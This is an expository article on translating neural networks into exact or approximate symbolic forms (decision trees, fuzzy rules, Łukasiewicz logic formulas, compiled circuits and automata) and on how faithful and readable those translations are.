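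In another test, Monke and colleagues applied the existing methods to both the network and its equivalent tree. The two sets of importance values should have matched, because a method that only queries a model can't distinguish two models that always give the same outputs. But on some classification datasets the values differed by more than 200%. Random sampling could have caused the difference. So could the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP query, since some of them may have had no path in the partial tree.

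Once RENTT had built a tree, it used the leaf formulas to explain individual predictions 300 to 500 times faster than LIME and 1,800 to 7,500 times faster than SHAP.

### Whether anyone can read the tree

The main objection to exact trees is that they are as hard to understand as the network, and often much longer. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units can represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share weights. Writing out the tree loses this compactness. Monke and colleagues concede that their trees are "too complex to understand" without further simplification.

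Individual rules are hard to read too. In the skin-colour problem from *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, one C5 rule classifies a pixel as skin if its blue value is above 92, its green value is at most 157 and its red value is above 231. An EC-DT rule for the same class has 11 conditions, including

−0.32·blue + 0.50·green − 0.10·red > 11.20

The C5 rule is easier to understand, but C5's rules disagree with the network on about 8% of test pixels. The exact rule can be drawn because there are only three inputs. If red is fixed at 255, the 11 conditions outline a polygon on a map of blue and green values. For an image with 784 pixels, each condition can involve 784 weights, so the rule can't be drawn this way.

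Defenders of exact trees can reply that nobody needs to read the whole tree. To explain one decision, a person can list the largest coefficients in its leaf formula or display the coefficients as an image. This summary is based on the network's actual behaviour rather than an estimate of it. For the applicant with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.5, the leaf formula shows that small changes in x2 have exactly zero effect. But this holds only while x2 stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so an accurate summary must also give the region's borders.

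Summaries of the whole network can lose much more information. Monke and colleagues define an input's global effect as the average of its coefficients over all the regions in the tree. In the loan network, the coefficients of x2 in the four regions are 0, 1, −1 and 0, which average to zero. x2 would therefore appear not to matter, although changing it can reverse the decision. The average also gives every region equal weight. In the coat-and-pullover network, a region with a handful of images would count as much as the one with 7,874. Their global measure of contribution uses absolute values, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling, but it also weights regions equally.

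Chu and colleagues got more readable formulas by changing how they trained the network. Shown as an image, the coefficients of their ordinary network for telling coats from pullovers were cluttered, while those of the constrained version highlighted the collar and chest of coats and the shoulders of pullovers. Test accuracy was almost the same, at 86.8% and 86.7%. This is encouraging for people who can choose how to train a network, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

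Exact trees can still be useful without reading every rule. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks behaved as a single linear formula on all the data, which suggests that those networks were more complicated than the task required. The tree also records how many training inputs reach each leaf, which can help identify regions where the network had little data to learn from. Monke and colleagues did not test whether any of these explanations help people, but they suggest a future user study.

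### Smooth activations and attention

The construction depends on activation functions with straight pieces. Sigmoid and tanh curve everywhere, so a network that uses them in its hidden layers has no linear regions. Aytekin notes that an exact tree for such a network would need infinitely many branches. Replacing each curve with several straight pieces gives a finite tree, but the tree is only approximate and grows quickly. Ten ReLU units allow 1,024 patterns, while ten units with ten pieces each allow ten billion.

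A network that ends in a sigmoid or softmax can still be converted, because the tree can apply that function to the result of the leaf formula. The tree can skip this step if it only has to reproduce the decision, since a sigmoid gives a probability of at least 0.5 exactly when the score is at least 0, and softmax gives the highest probability to the class with the highest score.

The construction fails for networks with attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text, even if all the other layers use ReLU. An attention layer multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 2x and 3x, their product is 6x², which is not linear on any interval. The layer then applies softmax to such products to get the attention weights, and multiplies those weights by other values that depend on the input. Fixing the attention weights at their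 values for one text makes this step linear, but the resulting formula doesn't account for how the weights would change with the text.

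## Exact translation into logical rules

A finite decision tree generally cannot match a network of logistic units exactly, but the network can still be translated exactly into fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule applies to the degree that its conditions hold, so several rules can contribute to the same output. In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) proved that a certain class of neural networks is equal to a class of fuzzy rule systems.

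### One fuzzy rule for each hidden unit

The logistic function is s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it can serve as the degree to which "x is large" is true. The proof combines such degrees with the operator

a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

This operator is easier to understand through odds. The odds of a degree a are a/(1 − a), and the formula above gives

odds of a ∗ b = (odds of a) × (odds of b)

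The odds of s(x) are e^x. The odds of s(x) ∗ s(y) are therefore e^x · e^y = e^(x + y), which are also the odds of s(x + y). Two degrees with the same odds are equal, so

s(x + y) = s(x) ∗ s(y)

A hidden unit that computes s(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b) therefore has the value s(w1·x1) ∗ s(w2·x2) ∗ s(b). This is a fuzzy rule with one condition for each input and a constant condition for b. If the unit's outgoing weight is v, the rule adds v times its degree of truth to the output. A network with one output and a single layer of m logistic hidden units becomes m rules, which together give the same numerical output as the network for every input.

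The operator ∗ combines truth values differently from both "and" and "or". Two conditions that are true to degree 0.8 combine to 0.94, and two at 0.3 combine to 0.16. Conditions at 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.63, and a condition at 0.5 changes nothing. Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, compare this with judging a car on several features, where good features reinforce one another, bad ones do too, and the two kinds offset each other. With an ordinary "and", a single bad feature would rule out the car.

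### Exact rules that mislead

A condition such as "w·x is large" still has to become a statement about x. Suppose "greater than approximately t" means that the degree of truth reaches 0.9 at t. The logistic function reaches 0.9 at about 2.2, so the condition becomes "x is greater than approximately 2.2/w" if the weight w is positive, and "x is not greater than approximately 2.2/|w|" if it is negative.

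One rule obtained in this way, from a network that classifies iris flowers, tests whether the sepal width is "not greater than approximately 137.5". This threshold corresponds to a weight of −0.016, which makes the condition true only to a degree of 0.48 to 0.49 for every flower in the standard iris data. These values are so close to the neutral value of 0.5 that the condition has almost no effect on the rule. The formula is exact, but anyone who reads the words in their usual sense will take the condition to be fully true, because sepal widths in the data run from 2.0 to 4.4 centimetres.

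In 2002 Castro, Mantas and Benítez extended the method so that each threshold lies within the range of its input, and their examples include rules for breast-cancer data. Their rules also need a new operator to join the conditions, as sepal width shows. The condition s(−1.6·(x − 3.2)) can be read as "the width is not greater than about 3.2", and its truth falls from 0.87 to 0.13 over the range of the data. However, it is 100 times as steep as the original condition, so joining it to the others with ∗ would give sepal width 100 times too much influence. An exact rule therefore needs an operator that scales the influence back down. The new threshold makes sense, but readers can no longer tell from it that sepal width hardly matters.

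Mantas and colleagues shorten the rules for networks that choose between two classes. They write one rule for each class. Each rule has one condition for each hidden unit and one for the output constant. Each hidden-unit condition concerns how similar the input is to the unit's weights, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. For a network with 100 inputs and five hidden units, this replaces about 500 conditions with 12.

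If the network's score is h, the first rule is true to degree s(k·h) and the second to degree s(−k·h), where k is a constant chosen by the analyst. The paper states the equivalence for k tending to infinity and uses k = 50 in its example. The rules give the same decision as the network for any positive k, because the first rule is at least as true as the second exactly when h is at least 0. A large k only brings the numerical output closer to the network's final answer of 1 or −1.

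The rules are short, but much of the difficulty moves into the weight lists, which the reader still has to interpret. The rules also use the word "larger" in an unusual way. In a network for the exclusive-or problem (answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on), one condition is that the similarity to a unit's weights is "approximately larger" than −0.06. When the similarity falls far below −0.06, this condition becomes neutral rather than false, because its degree never drops below 0.5. Mantas and colleagues attach a special label to "larger" to warn readers of this.

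### The all-permutations rule base

Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, presented a different set of fuzzy rules, the all-permutations fuzzy rule base, that is equivalent to a standard feedforward network. It has one rule for every combination of "large" and "small" among the hidden units' sums. The rules use an ordinary "and", calculated by multiplying degrees.

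The equivalence is easiest to see with tanh, an activation function that rises from −1 to 1. Let t = s(2z) be the degree to which z is large, and 1 − t the degree to which it is small. Then

tanh(z) = t − (1 − t)

For a network with two hidden units and the output a0 + a1·tanh(z1) + a2·tanh(z2), the rules are:

| Condition | Degree of truth | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| z1 large and z2 large | t1·t2 | a0 + a1 + a2 |
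| z1 large and z2 small | t1·(1 − t2) | a0 + a1 − a2 |
| z1 small and z2 large | (1 − t1)·t2 | a0 − a1 + a2 |
| z1 small and z2 small | (1 − t1)·(1 − t2) | a0 − a1 − a2 |

The rule base outputs the average of the four conclusions, weighted by their degrees, which add up to 1. The conclusions containing +a1 have a total weight of t1, and those containing −a1 have a total weight of 1 − t1, so a1 contributes a1·(t1 − (1 − t1)) = a1·tanh(z1), exactly as in the network. The same holds for a2.

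Suppose a0 = 0, a1 = 2, a2 = 1, t1 = 0.9 and t2 = 0.3. The hidden values are 0.8 and −0.4, so the network outputs 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. The four rules have conclusions of 3, 1, −1 and −3, with degrees of 0.27, 0.63, 0.03 and 0.07. The average of the conclusions, weighted by these degrees, is also 1.2.

Each rule has a familiar form and a fixed conclusion, but a network with m hidden units needs 2^m rules. The 1997 translation needs only one rule per hidden unit, but it uses a less familiar operator.

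In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (2007), Kolman and Margaliot apply the equivalence to a network that recognises digits on an LED display and describe the result as symbolic and comprehensible. The rules people read in such applications are probably not the exact rule base, since the later monograph on the method, *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2008), has a chapter on rule simplification between the chapters on the equivalence and on knowledge extraction.

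Simplification can break the equivalence. Deleting a hidden unit with outgoing weight *a* halves the number of rules, but it can change the output by almost |*a*|. The decision is guaranteed to stay the same only if the output is at least |*a*| from the threshold.

In *Neural Network Rule Extraction and the LED Display Recognition Problem*, Setiono and Tanaka (2010) obtained simpler rules for the same task, with conditions that are either true or false. They also started from smaller, pruned networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving up fuzzy rules. In *Knowledge extraction from support vector machines*, Duenyas and Margaliot (2015) extended the all-permutations base to some support vector machines, which classify each input by comparing it with selected training examples. The number of rules depends on the number of selected examples.

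### Łukasiewicz networks

If a unit clips its sum to the range from 0 to 1, it can compute a logical connective directly. Łukasiewicz logic, a form of fuzzy logic, defines:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

One unit with weights of 1 or −1 and a whole-number constant can compute each of these. Alvarez, Urenda and colleagues show that these are the only versions of fuzzy "and" and "or" that a one-layer network can represent.

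The loan network's hidden units already have this form. When x1 and x2 are between 0 and 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is "x1 and x2", and ReLU(x1 − x2) is "x1 and not x2". The two values never add up to more than 1, so adding them gives "or". The network therefore accepts an applicant exactly when the formula

(x1 and x2) or (x1 and not x2)

is true to a degree of at least 0.5. In ordinary logic, this formula reduces to x1, and x2 makes no difference. In Łukasiewicz logic it does not reduce. With x1 = 0.6, it is true to degree 0.6 when x2 is 0 but only 0.2 when x2 is 0.5, so the network accepts the first applicant and refuses the second. The formula is exact and fits on one line, yet a reader who simplified it in the usual way would misunderstand the network.

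Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics*, gives a test for reading a unit as a logical formula. A unit with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 joins its inputs with "and" if its constant is 1 − p, and with "or" if its constant is n. In both cases, inputs with a weight of −1 are negated.

Some units fail this test, such as clip(x2 + x3 − x1), whose constant is 0 instead of −1 or 1. Leandro tries to break such units into chains of two-input units. The possible chains for this one give three formulas, each wrong on one of the eight combinations of yes-or-no inputs. Leandro therefore calls the unit un-representable and replaces it with the closest approximation.

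An exact formula does exist, though:

(x2 and x3) or (not x1 and (x2 or x3))

If x2 + x3 is at most 1, the first part is 0 and the second is x2 + x3 − x1, or 0 if that is negative. If x2 + x3 is above 1, the two parts are x2 + x3 − 1 and 1 − x1, which again add up to x2 + x3 − x1. The approximation therefore comes from the search for chains, not from a limit of the logic. By McNaughton's theorem, Łukasiewicz formulas can express every continuous piecewise linear function with whole-number coefficients whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. Every network of clipped units with whole-number weights and constants computes such a function, although the formula may be very long.

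### Rounding the weights

Ordinary training doesn't produce whole-number weights, so Leandro's methods push the weights towards −1, 0 or 1 during training and then round them, a process called crystallization. The formula is exact only for the rounded network. For example, rounding turns clip(0.8·x1 + 0.9·x2 − 0.7) into clip(x1 + x2 − 1), which is "x1 and x2". When both inputs are 0.6, the original unit outputs 0.32 and the rounded one outputs 0.2.

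One training method in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (September 2026) calculates every output during training with rounded weights, which avoids a sudden change at the end. Like the constrained training of Chu and colleagues, it helps only people who can choose how to train the network.

The 2026 paper also adds shortcut connections, which carry a layer's inputs past it and merge them with its outputs. A merging unit has two weights of 1, so if its constant rounds to −1 or 0, it is always an "and" or an "or". The layer inside the shortcut has no such guarantee, so it may produce a formula F that nobody can read, and then a combined formula such as "F and x1" is of little use.

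The paper's most striking result concerns MONK-3, an artificial problem in which a program has to classify robots described by six attributes. In one run, the training converged after six steps to a network with the exact formula

not (body shape or jacket colour)

and an accuracy of 97.2%. The formula names attributes without their values, but the accuracy fits "octagonal body" and "blue jacket". On that reading, the network answers yes to every robot that has neither.

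The paper attributes the remaining 2.8% of errors to incorrect labels, but a missing exception explains them better. The noise in MONK-3 is in the training labels, and the test set contains each of the 432 possible robots once. In the standard definition of the problem, robots with a green jacket and a sword also belong to the class, even if their bodies are octagonal. Twelve of the robots have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, and 12 errors in 432 is 2.8%.

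The 97.2% was also well above the training method's average accuracy of 71.4% over ten runs. The two other training methods averaged 63.2% and 47.2%. A formula for heart disease uses five of 22 inputs and identified 21 of the 24 patients with the disease in the test set, with an overall accuracy of 85%. But the paper's main results give the same training method an accuracy of 60.0% in all ten runs on this dataset, and the paper says that the models from these runs gave every patient the same answer. Either the 85% comes from another run or one of the figures is wrong.

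Earlier experiments by Leandro did better on problems that suited the logic. Given all 4,096 rows of a truth table, the method recovered a formula equivalent to the one that had generated it. In a dataset describing 8,124 mushrooms, a formula with two alternatives misclassified 48. The stated accuracy of 98.9% seems to be based on only the 4,208 edible mushrooms, since 48 errors among all 8,124 would give 99.4%. When Leandro demanded higher accuracy, the trained networks more often contained units that his procedure could only approximate.

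### Compiling networks into circuits

If every input is yes or no and every hidden unit is fully on or off, the whole network is an ordinary logical function. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, translate such networks into logical circuits in three steps:

1. Turn each unit into a decision diagram.
2. Connect the diagrams in the same way as the units in the network.
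3. Compile the combined circuit into a form that can answer questions quickly.

For the first step, they give the example of a unit that turns on when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

If C is off, either A or B is enough to turn the unit on, and if C is on, both are needed. Replacing the condition with A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same answer in all eight cases. Rounding loses nothing here because the inputs are always 0 or 1. With yes-or-no inputs, this is also the function that Leandro's chains could not represent.

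An ordered binary decision diagram is like a decision tree that tests the inputs in the same order on every path and merges identical branches. The diagram for the rounded unit tests A, then B, then C. After A and B, the total weight of the active inputs is 0, 1 or 2. The unit stays off if the total is 0 and turns on if it is 2, whatever C is. The two paths with a total of 1 share a single test of C. The diagram therefore needs four tests, while a full tree needs seven.

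With whole-number weights, the number of possible totals limits the size of the diagram. The diagram for a unit with n inputs has at most on the order of n·W nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With arbitrary weights, the known bound is on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, which is more than 10^38 for 256 inputs.

Shi and colleagues tested how rounding the weights affects single units with 256 inputs, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Accuracy was 98.6% when they kept two digits of each weight and about 97.8% when they kept one. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. The method works for units with hundreds of inputs, but the diagram is exact only for the rounded weights.

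### What the circuits make easy

Connecting the units' diagrams gives an exact circuit, but it may not be useful for tasks such as counting the inputs that make it output yes. If the parts joined by an "and" share no inputs, a program can count each part's solutions separately and multiply the counts. If the parts joined by an "or" are never true together, it can add their counts. In the example above, "C off, and A or B on" has 1 × 3 = 3 solutions and "all three on" has one, so the unit turns on in four of the eight cases.

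Sentential decision diagrams, the circuits that Shi and colleagues use for the whole network, have both properties and can be exponentially smaller than ordered binary decision diagrams. A program builds them from the inputs upwards. Combining two diagrams takes time roughly proportional to the product of their sizes, but a long series of combinations can still take exponential time.

The largest example was a small convolutional network that distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. A 3-by-3 filter reduced each image to a 7-by-7 grid, a 2-by-2 filter reduced that to a 3-by-3 grid, and a single unit produced the output. The network had 256 inputs, but no unit had more than nine, which made the first step much easier than in a fully connected network. The translation had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections.

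The researchers trained the network with smooth sigmoid units, then replaced them with on-or-off units before compiling it into a circuit. The circuit therefore matches the altered network exactly.

The 5,900 nodes are too many for a person to read as an explanation, but a program can use them to answer questions that are very hard to answer from the weights. It can list the pixels that never affect the decision and those that can only change it in one direction, and it can find a smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine a particular decision. In the network for zeros and ones, a block of pixels near the middle had no effect because the final unit did not depend on the filter output that used them.

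Counting can also measure how easily decisions change. For a positive decision, a program finds all the inputs that stay positive after any single pixel is flipped. It then keeps only the inputs that remain in this set after another flip, and repeats this step on each smaller set. The number of inputs removed at each step gives the average number of flips needed to change a decision.

Shi and colleagues compared two networks for telling ones from twos, with the same architecture but different starting weights:

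| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the circuit | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips to change a decision, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips to change a decision, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

The networks differ by little more than one percentage point in accuracy but by a factor of three in robustness over all 2^256 images. However, most of those images are noise, and the robustness gap is much smaller on real digits.

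A solver for logical satisfiability can search for an input that breaks a rule without compiling the network into a circuit, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this approach scales to larger networks. Compilation is useful when the question involves counting, or when someone wants to ask many questions about the same network. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) uses compiled networks to calculate the contribution of each input.

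In 2019 Shih, Darwiche and Choi combined the two approaches. Their method builds a candidate decision diagram, and a solver looks for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. The method corrects the diagram after each disagreement, and when the solver proves that none remain, the diagram is exact for the inputs under consideration. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) criticises this method for its restricted weights and argues that the earlier compilers can handle only small networks.

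Size is also a problem for methods that produce rule lists instead of circuits. *NN2Rules* (2022) derives each unit's rules by combining the rules of the units that feed it. If p units feed it and each has n rules, there can be n^p combinations, or ten billion for ten units with ten rules each. The method reduces the work by writing every rule with the inputs in the same order, much as a decision diagram does.

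## Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Checking every possible input, which works in principle for a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs, is impossible for a recurrent network, because it reads sequences of any length. It reads one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. After each symbol x_t it computes a new hidden state from the old one:

h_t = g(h_(t−1), x_t)

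When the sequence ends, the network accepts or rejects it according to the last hidden state.

A finite automaton also accepts or rejects strings, but it uses a finite set of states. It has a start state, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a label on each state for "accept" or "reject". For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly the strings with an even number of 1s by switching states on each 1 and staying in the same state on each 0.

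Two automata with m and n states are equivalent if they agree on every string shorter than m + n, so a finite test can decide whether they are equivalent. A network on a real computer is a finite automaton, because its hidden state has finitely many bits. But *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) puts the number of states at 2^(kD) for a network with D hidden numbers of k bits each. With 100 numbers of 32 bits, that is about 10^963 states, too many to write down the automaton or run the test.

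### Clustering the hidden states

In the 1990s, researchers noticed that the hidden states of trained networks tend to form clusters, and they treated each cluster as one state of an automaton. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divide each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden states into q^N boxes for N units. Their method then works as follows:

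1. Make the box that contains the initial hidden state the start state.
2. Feed the network each possible symbol and record which box the new hidden state falls in.
3. If the box is new, add it as a state and continue from the hidden state that reached it first. If the box is already known, record only the transition.
4. When no new boxes appear, merge the states that behave alike.

A small invented network shows how this loses fidelity. It has one hidden number, h, which starts at 0. Each 1 in the string adds 0.2 to h, up to a maximum of 1, and each 0 leaves h unchanged. The network accepts the string if h ends above 0.5, which requires at least three 1s. With two intervals, the first 1 moves h from 0 to 0.2, which is in the same interval, so the method records a loop and stops. The resulting automaton rejects every string. Three or four intervals give the same result. With six, each possible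 value of h falls in its own interval, and the automaton is exact.

Omlin and Giles therefore increase q until the automaton classifies all the training strings correctly. This test compares the automaton with the true labels, not with the network's answers to other strings. Casey showed in 1996 that this kind of extraction works if the network models a finite automaton robustly, but a trained network may not do so. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later review, describes the field's aim as finding machines that mimic the network "to a satisfactory degree".

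The extracted automata often classified strings more accurately than the networks did. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time on average and the extracted automata 0.02%. The automata must therefore have disagreed with the networks on at least 4.5% of these strings, so someone who studied only the automata would miss almost all of the networks' mistakes.

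In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles attribute such mistakes to unstable hidden states, which make networks less reliable on long strings. Extraction removes this instability because it always continues from the first hidden state that reached a box and ignores later ones that have drifted.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), builds an automaton without looking at hidden states. It learns a regular language, a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises, from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

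The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* uses the example of a language containing every string of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner keeps a list of access words, one for each state it has found, and a list of endings that distinguish those states. Both lists initially contain only the empty word.

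1. The empty word, "a" and "b" are all outside the language, so one state seems to be enough. The learner proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and the teacher replies with the counterexample "bbb".
2. The proposed automaton ignores the first b. But "bbb" is in the language and "bb" is not, so the first b matters. The learner adds the access word "b" and the ending "bb". It now proposes two rejecting states that alternate with each b, and the teacher replies with "bbb" again.
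3. The new automaton treats "bb" like the empty word. Adding one more b shows that they differ, because "bbb" is in the language and "b" is not. The learner adds the access word "bb" and the ending "b".
4. The learner tries all the endings after "bbb" and finds that it matches none of the known states, so "bbb" becomes the fourth. "bbbb" behaves like the empty word.

The answers to the membership queries now form this table:

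| Access word | No ending | Ending "b" | Ending "bb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

The next automaton has one state per row. Each b moves it to the state for the next row, or from the last row back to the first, and each a leaves the state unchanged. This automaton is correct, so the teacher accepts it.

Two access words with different rows can't lead to the same state, so L* never creates more states than the smallest correct automaton has. If that automaton has m states, this version of the algorithm makes at most m equivalence queries.

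L* is exact only if the teacher answers the equivalence queries correctly. A teacher who checked only strings of up to two letters would have accepted the first proposal, which rejects everything. Running a neural network on a string answers a membership query, but there is no direct way to answer an equivalence query. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls answering equivalence queries "almost always infeasible" in practical systems. The usual substitute is to test the proposed automaton on random strings, which can bound its fidelity but can't prove equivalence.

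### Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's search for counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network's hidden states to look for counterexamples more efficiently. They compare the automaton that L* proposes with a rougher one, built by partitioning the hidden states much as Omlin and Giles did. If the two automata classify a string differently, at least one of them must differ from the network on that string.

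The search follows both automata in parallel, symbol by symbol. If it meets a string that the proposed automaton and the network classify differently, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it looks for two strings that end in the same piece of the partition but in different states of the proposed automaton. Some ending must separate those two states, so the program adds this ending to both strings and runs them through the network. There are two possible outcomes:

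- The network disagrees with the proposed automaton on one of the strings. That string goes back to L* as a counterexample.
- The network agrees with the proposed automaton on both. The partition has then merged hidden states that behave differently, so the program splits that piece and starts the search again.

Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it. But the search can end too early if both automata make the same mistake, since they then agree and the program accepts an incorrect automaton. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the automata does not guarantee equivalence with the network.

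They tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two common types of recurrent network:

| Language | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven standard test languages (the Tomita grammars) | Under 2 seconds each | The correct automaton every time |
| 54 random languages with 5 or 10 states | Up to 30 seconds each | The search accepted the correct automaton in 36 cases |
| Balanced brackets with letters in between | 400-second limit | Automata correct to a nesting depth of 8, with 99.98% fidelity on the training strings |
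| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 400-second limit | 118 states, with at least 99.9% fidelity on samples |
| Simple email addresses | 400-second limit | No usable automaton |

With two intervals per unit, Omlin and Giles's method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on networks trained on random ten-state languages. Its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

The equivalence check failed for one of the 54 random languages. The search accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The three automata in that group matched their networks on an average of 93% of ten-symbol strings, so if the other two matched perfectly, this one matched on only about 79%.

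The counterexamples were useful even when extraction failed. The email network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, yet within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A perfect score on 2,000 random strings only limits the error rate to about 0.15%, so many such mistakes are still possible. Random sampling found no new counterexample for this network in 400 seconds.

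For the network trained on the digits 1 to 5, L* proposed an automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. 85 seconds later, the search found a counterexample, the string "aca11", which the network wrongly accepted. A user who had stopped the search after the first minute would have been left with an inaccurate description of the network.

### Networks that count

No finite automaton recognises balanced brackets of unlimited depth. An automaton with n states must be in the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets, i and j, both at most n. If i closing brackets follow, it accepts both strings or rejects both, although only one is balanced. In Weiss and colleagues' experiment, each counterexample let the automaton handle one more level of nesting, and the process could never have reached the full language.

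*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) shows that LSTMs can count without limit, whereas GRUs and simple recurrent networks are finite-state. The result assumes that the counter can keep growing, but real hardware limits it. If an LSTM adds 1 to a 32-bit floating-point number for each bracket, the count gets stuck at 16,777,216. A real LSTM is therefore still a finite automaton, with a separate state for each of nearly 17 million counts.

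A richer rule language would describe such a network much more briefly. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) extends the L* approach to automata with a counter. The method needs a teacher that always returns the shortest counterexample, and shortest counterexamples are even harder to get from a neural network than ordinary counterexamples.

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether two recurrent networks with unlimited precision are equivalent, meaning that they assign the same probability to every string. For any computer program, one can build a network that simulates it one step per symbol. The network gives the next symbol a probability of ½ until the program halts, and a different probability after that. If the program never halts, this network is equivalent to one that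 always outputs ½, and otherwise it is not. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) extends the result to comparing a network with a finite automaton. It also proves that comparing them only on strings up to a given length is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. EXP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

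These theorems concern the worst case, and some networks are easy to describe exactly. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata from networks that track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If two strings produce exactly the same hidden state, the network must treat them alike whatever input follows. A network with only a few distinct hidden states, such as the invented network with steps of 0.2, therefore gives an exact automaton. If the program also merges hidden states that are only nearly equal, the automaton is no longer guaranteed to be equivalent to the network.

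### Recent extractions that were only tested

Most recent work tests the extracted model on samples. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles inputs that are lists of real numbers instead of symbols from a finite alphabet. Its method learns from a fixed set of examples, without equivalence queries. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses automata in place of recurrent networks that choose actions, and matches the two on sampled runs.

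Transformers don't pass a hidden state from one symbol to the next, but L* can still query them. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) recovered the correct automaton for every language its transformers had learned. It compared the automata with the transformers on test strings of length 100.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) extracts programs instead of automata. RASP is a programming language whose operations, such as selecting positions in a text and averaging their contents, mirror a transformer's layers. The paper proves that its version of RASP can express certain transformers exactly. The proof applies only if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal values by an amount that depends on the input.

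The exact program can be very long. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, it had 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one. Pruning reduced both to three lines, which average the symbols over all positions and pick the one with the largest share. Huang and colleagues check the short programs only by testing, and count an extraction as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols.

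By this standard, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages for which the transformers also worked on inputs longer than those in training. They failed on the three tasks and three languages for which the transformers did not work on longer inputs.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes extraction easier by designing a transformer for it, with attention that learns to pick out single positions. The paper fits a formula to each small component and assembles the formulas into Python code. It tests the code but doesn't prove it equivalent to the transformer.

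### Recent extractions with proofs

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) shows that formal verification can find mismatches that testing misses. The paper extracted one program for a task involving quotation marks and another for a task involving brackets, and both had 100% agreement on a finite dataset. A solver then found a counterexample to the quotation program and verified the bracket program. The verification covers a bounded set of inputs and relies on a small ReLU network fitted to part of the transformer, so it doesn't extend to the whole language model.

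Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, prove results for inputs of any length. They train small recurrent networks to do arithmetic by moving around a grid and reading and writing one symbol at a time. Some of the networks learned addition from numbers of at most three digits and then added 5,000-digit numbers correctly, which can take 50 million steps.

One extraction method, like the clustering used in the 1990s, groups hidden states that lie close together. It halves the permitted distance whenever a group leads to contradictory transitions. GPT-6 Astra generated eight proofs, which researchers verified, that extracted automata carry out the intended algorithms on every valid input.

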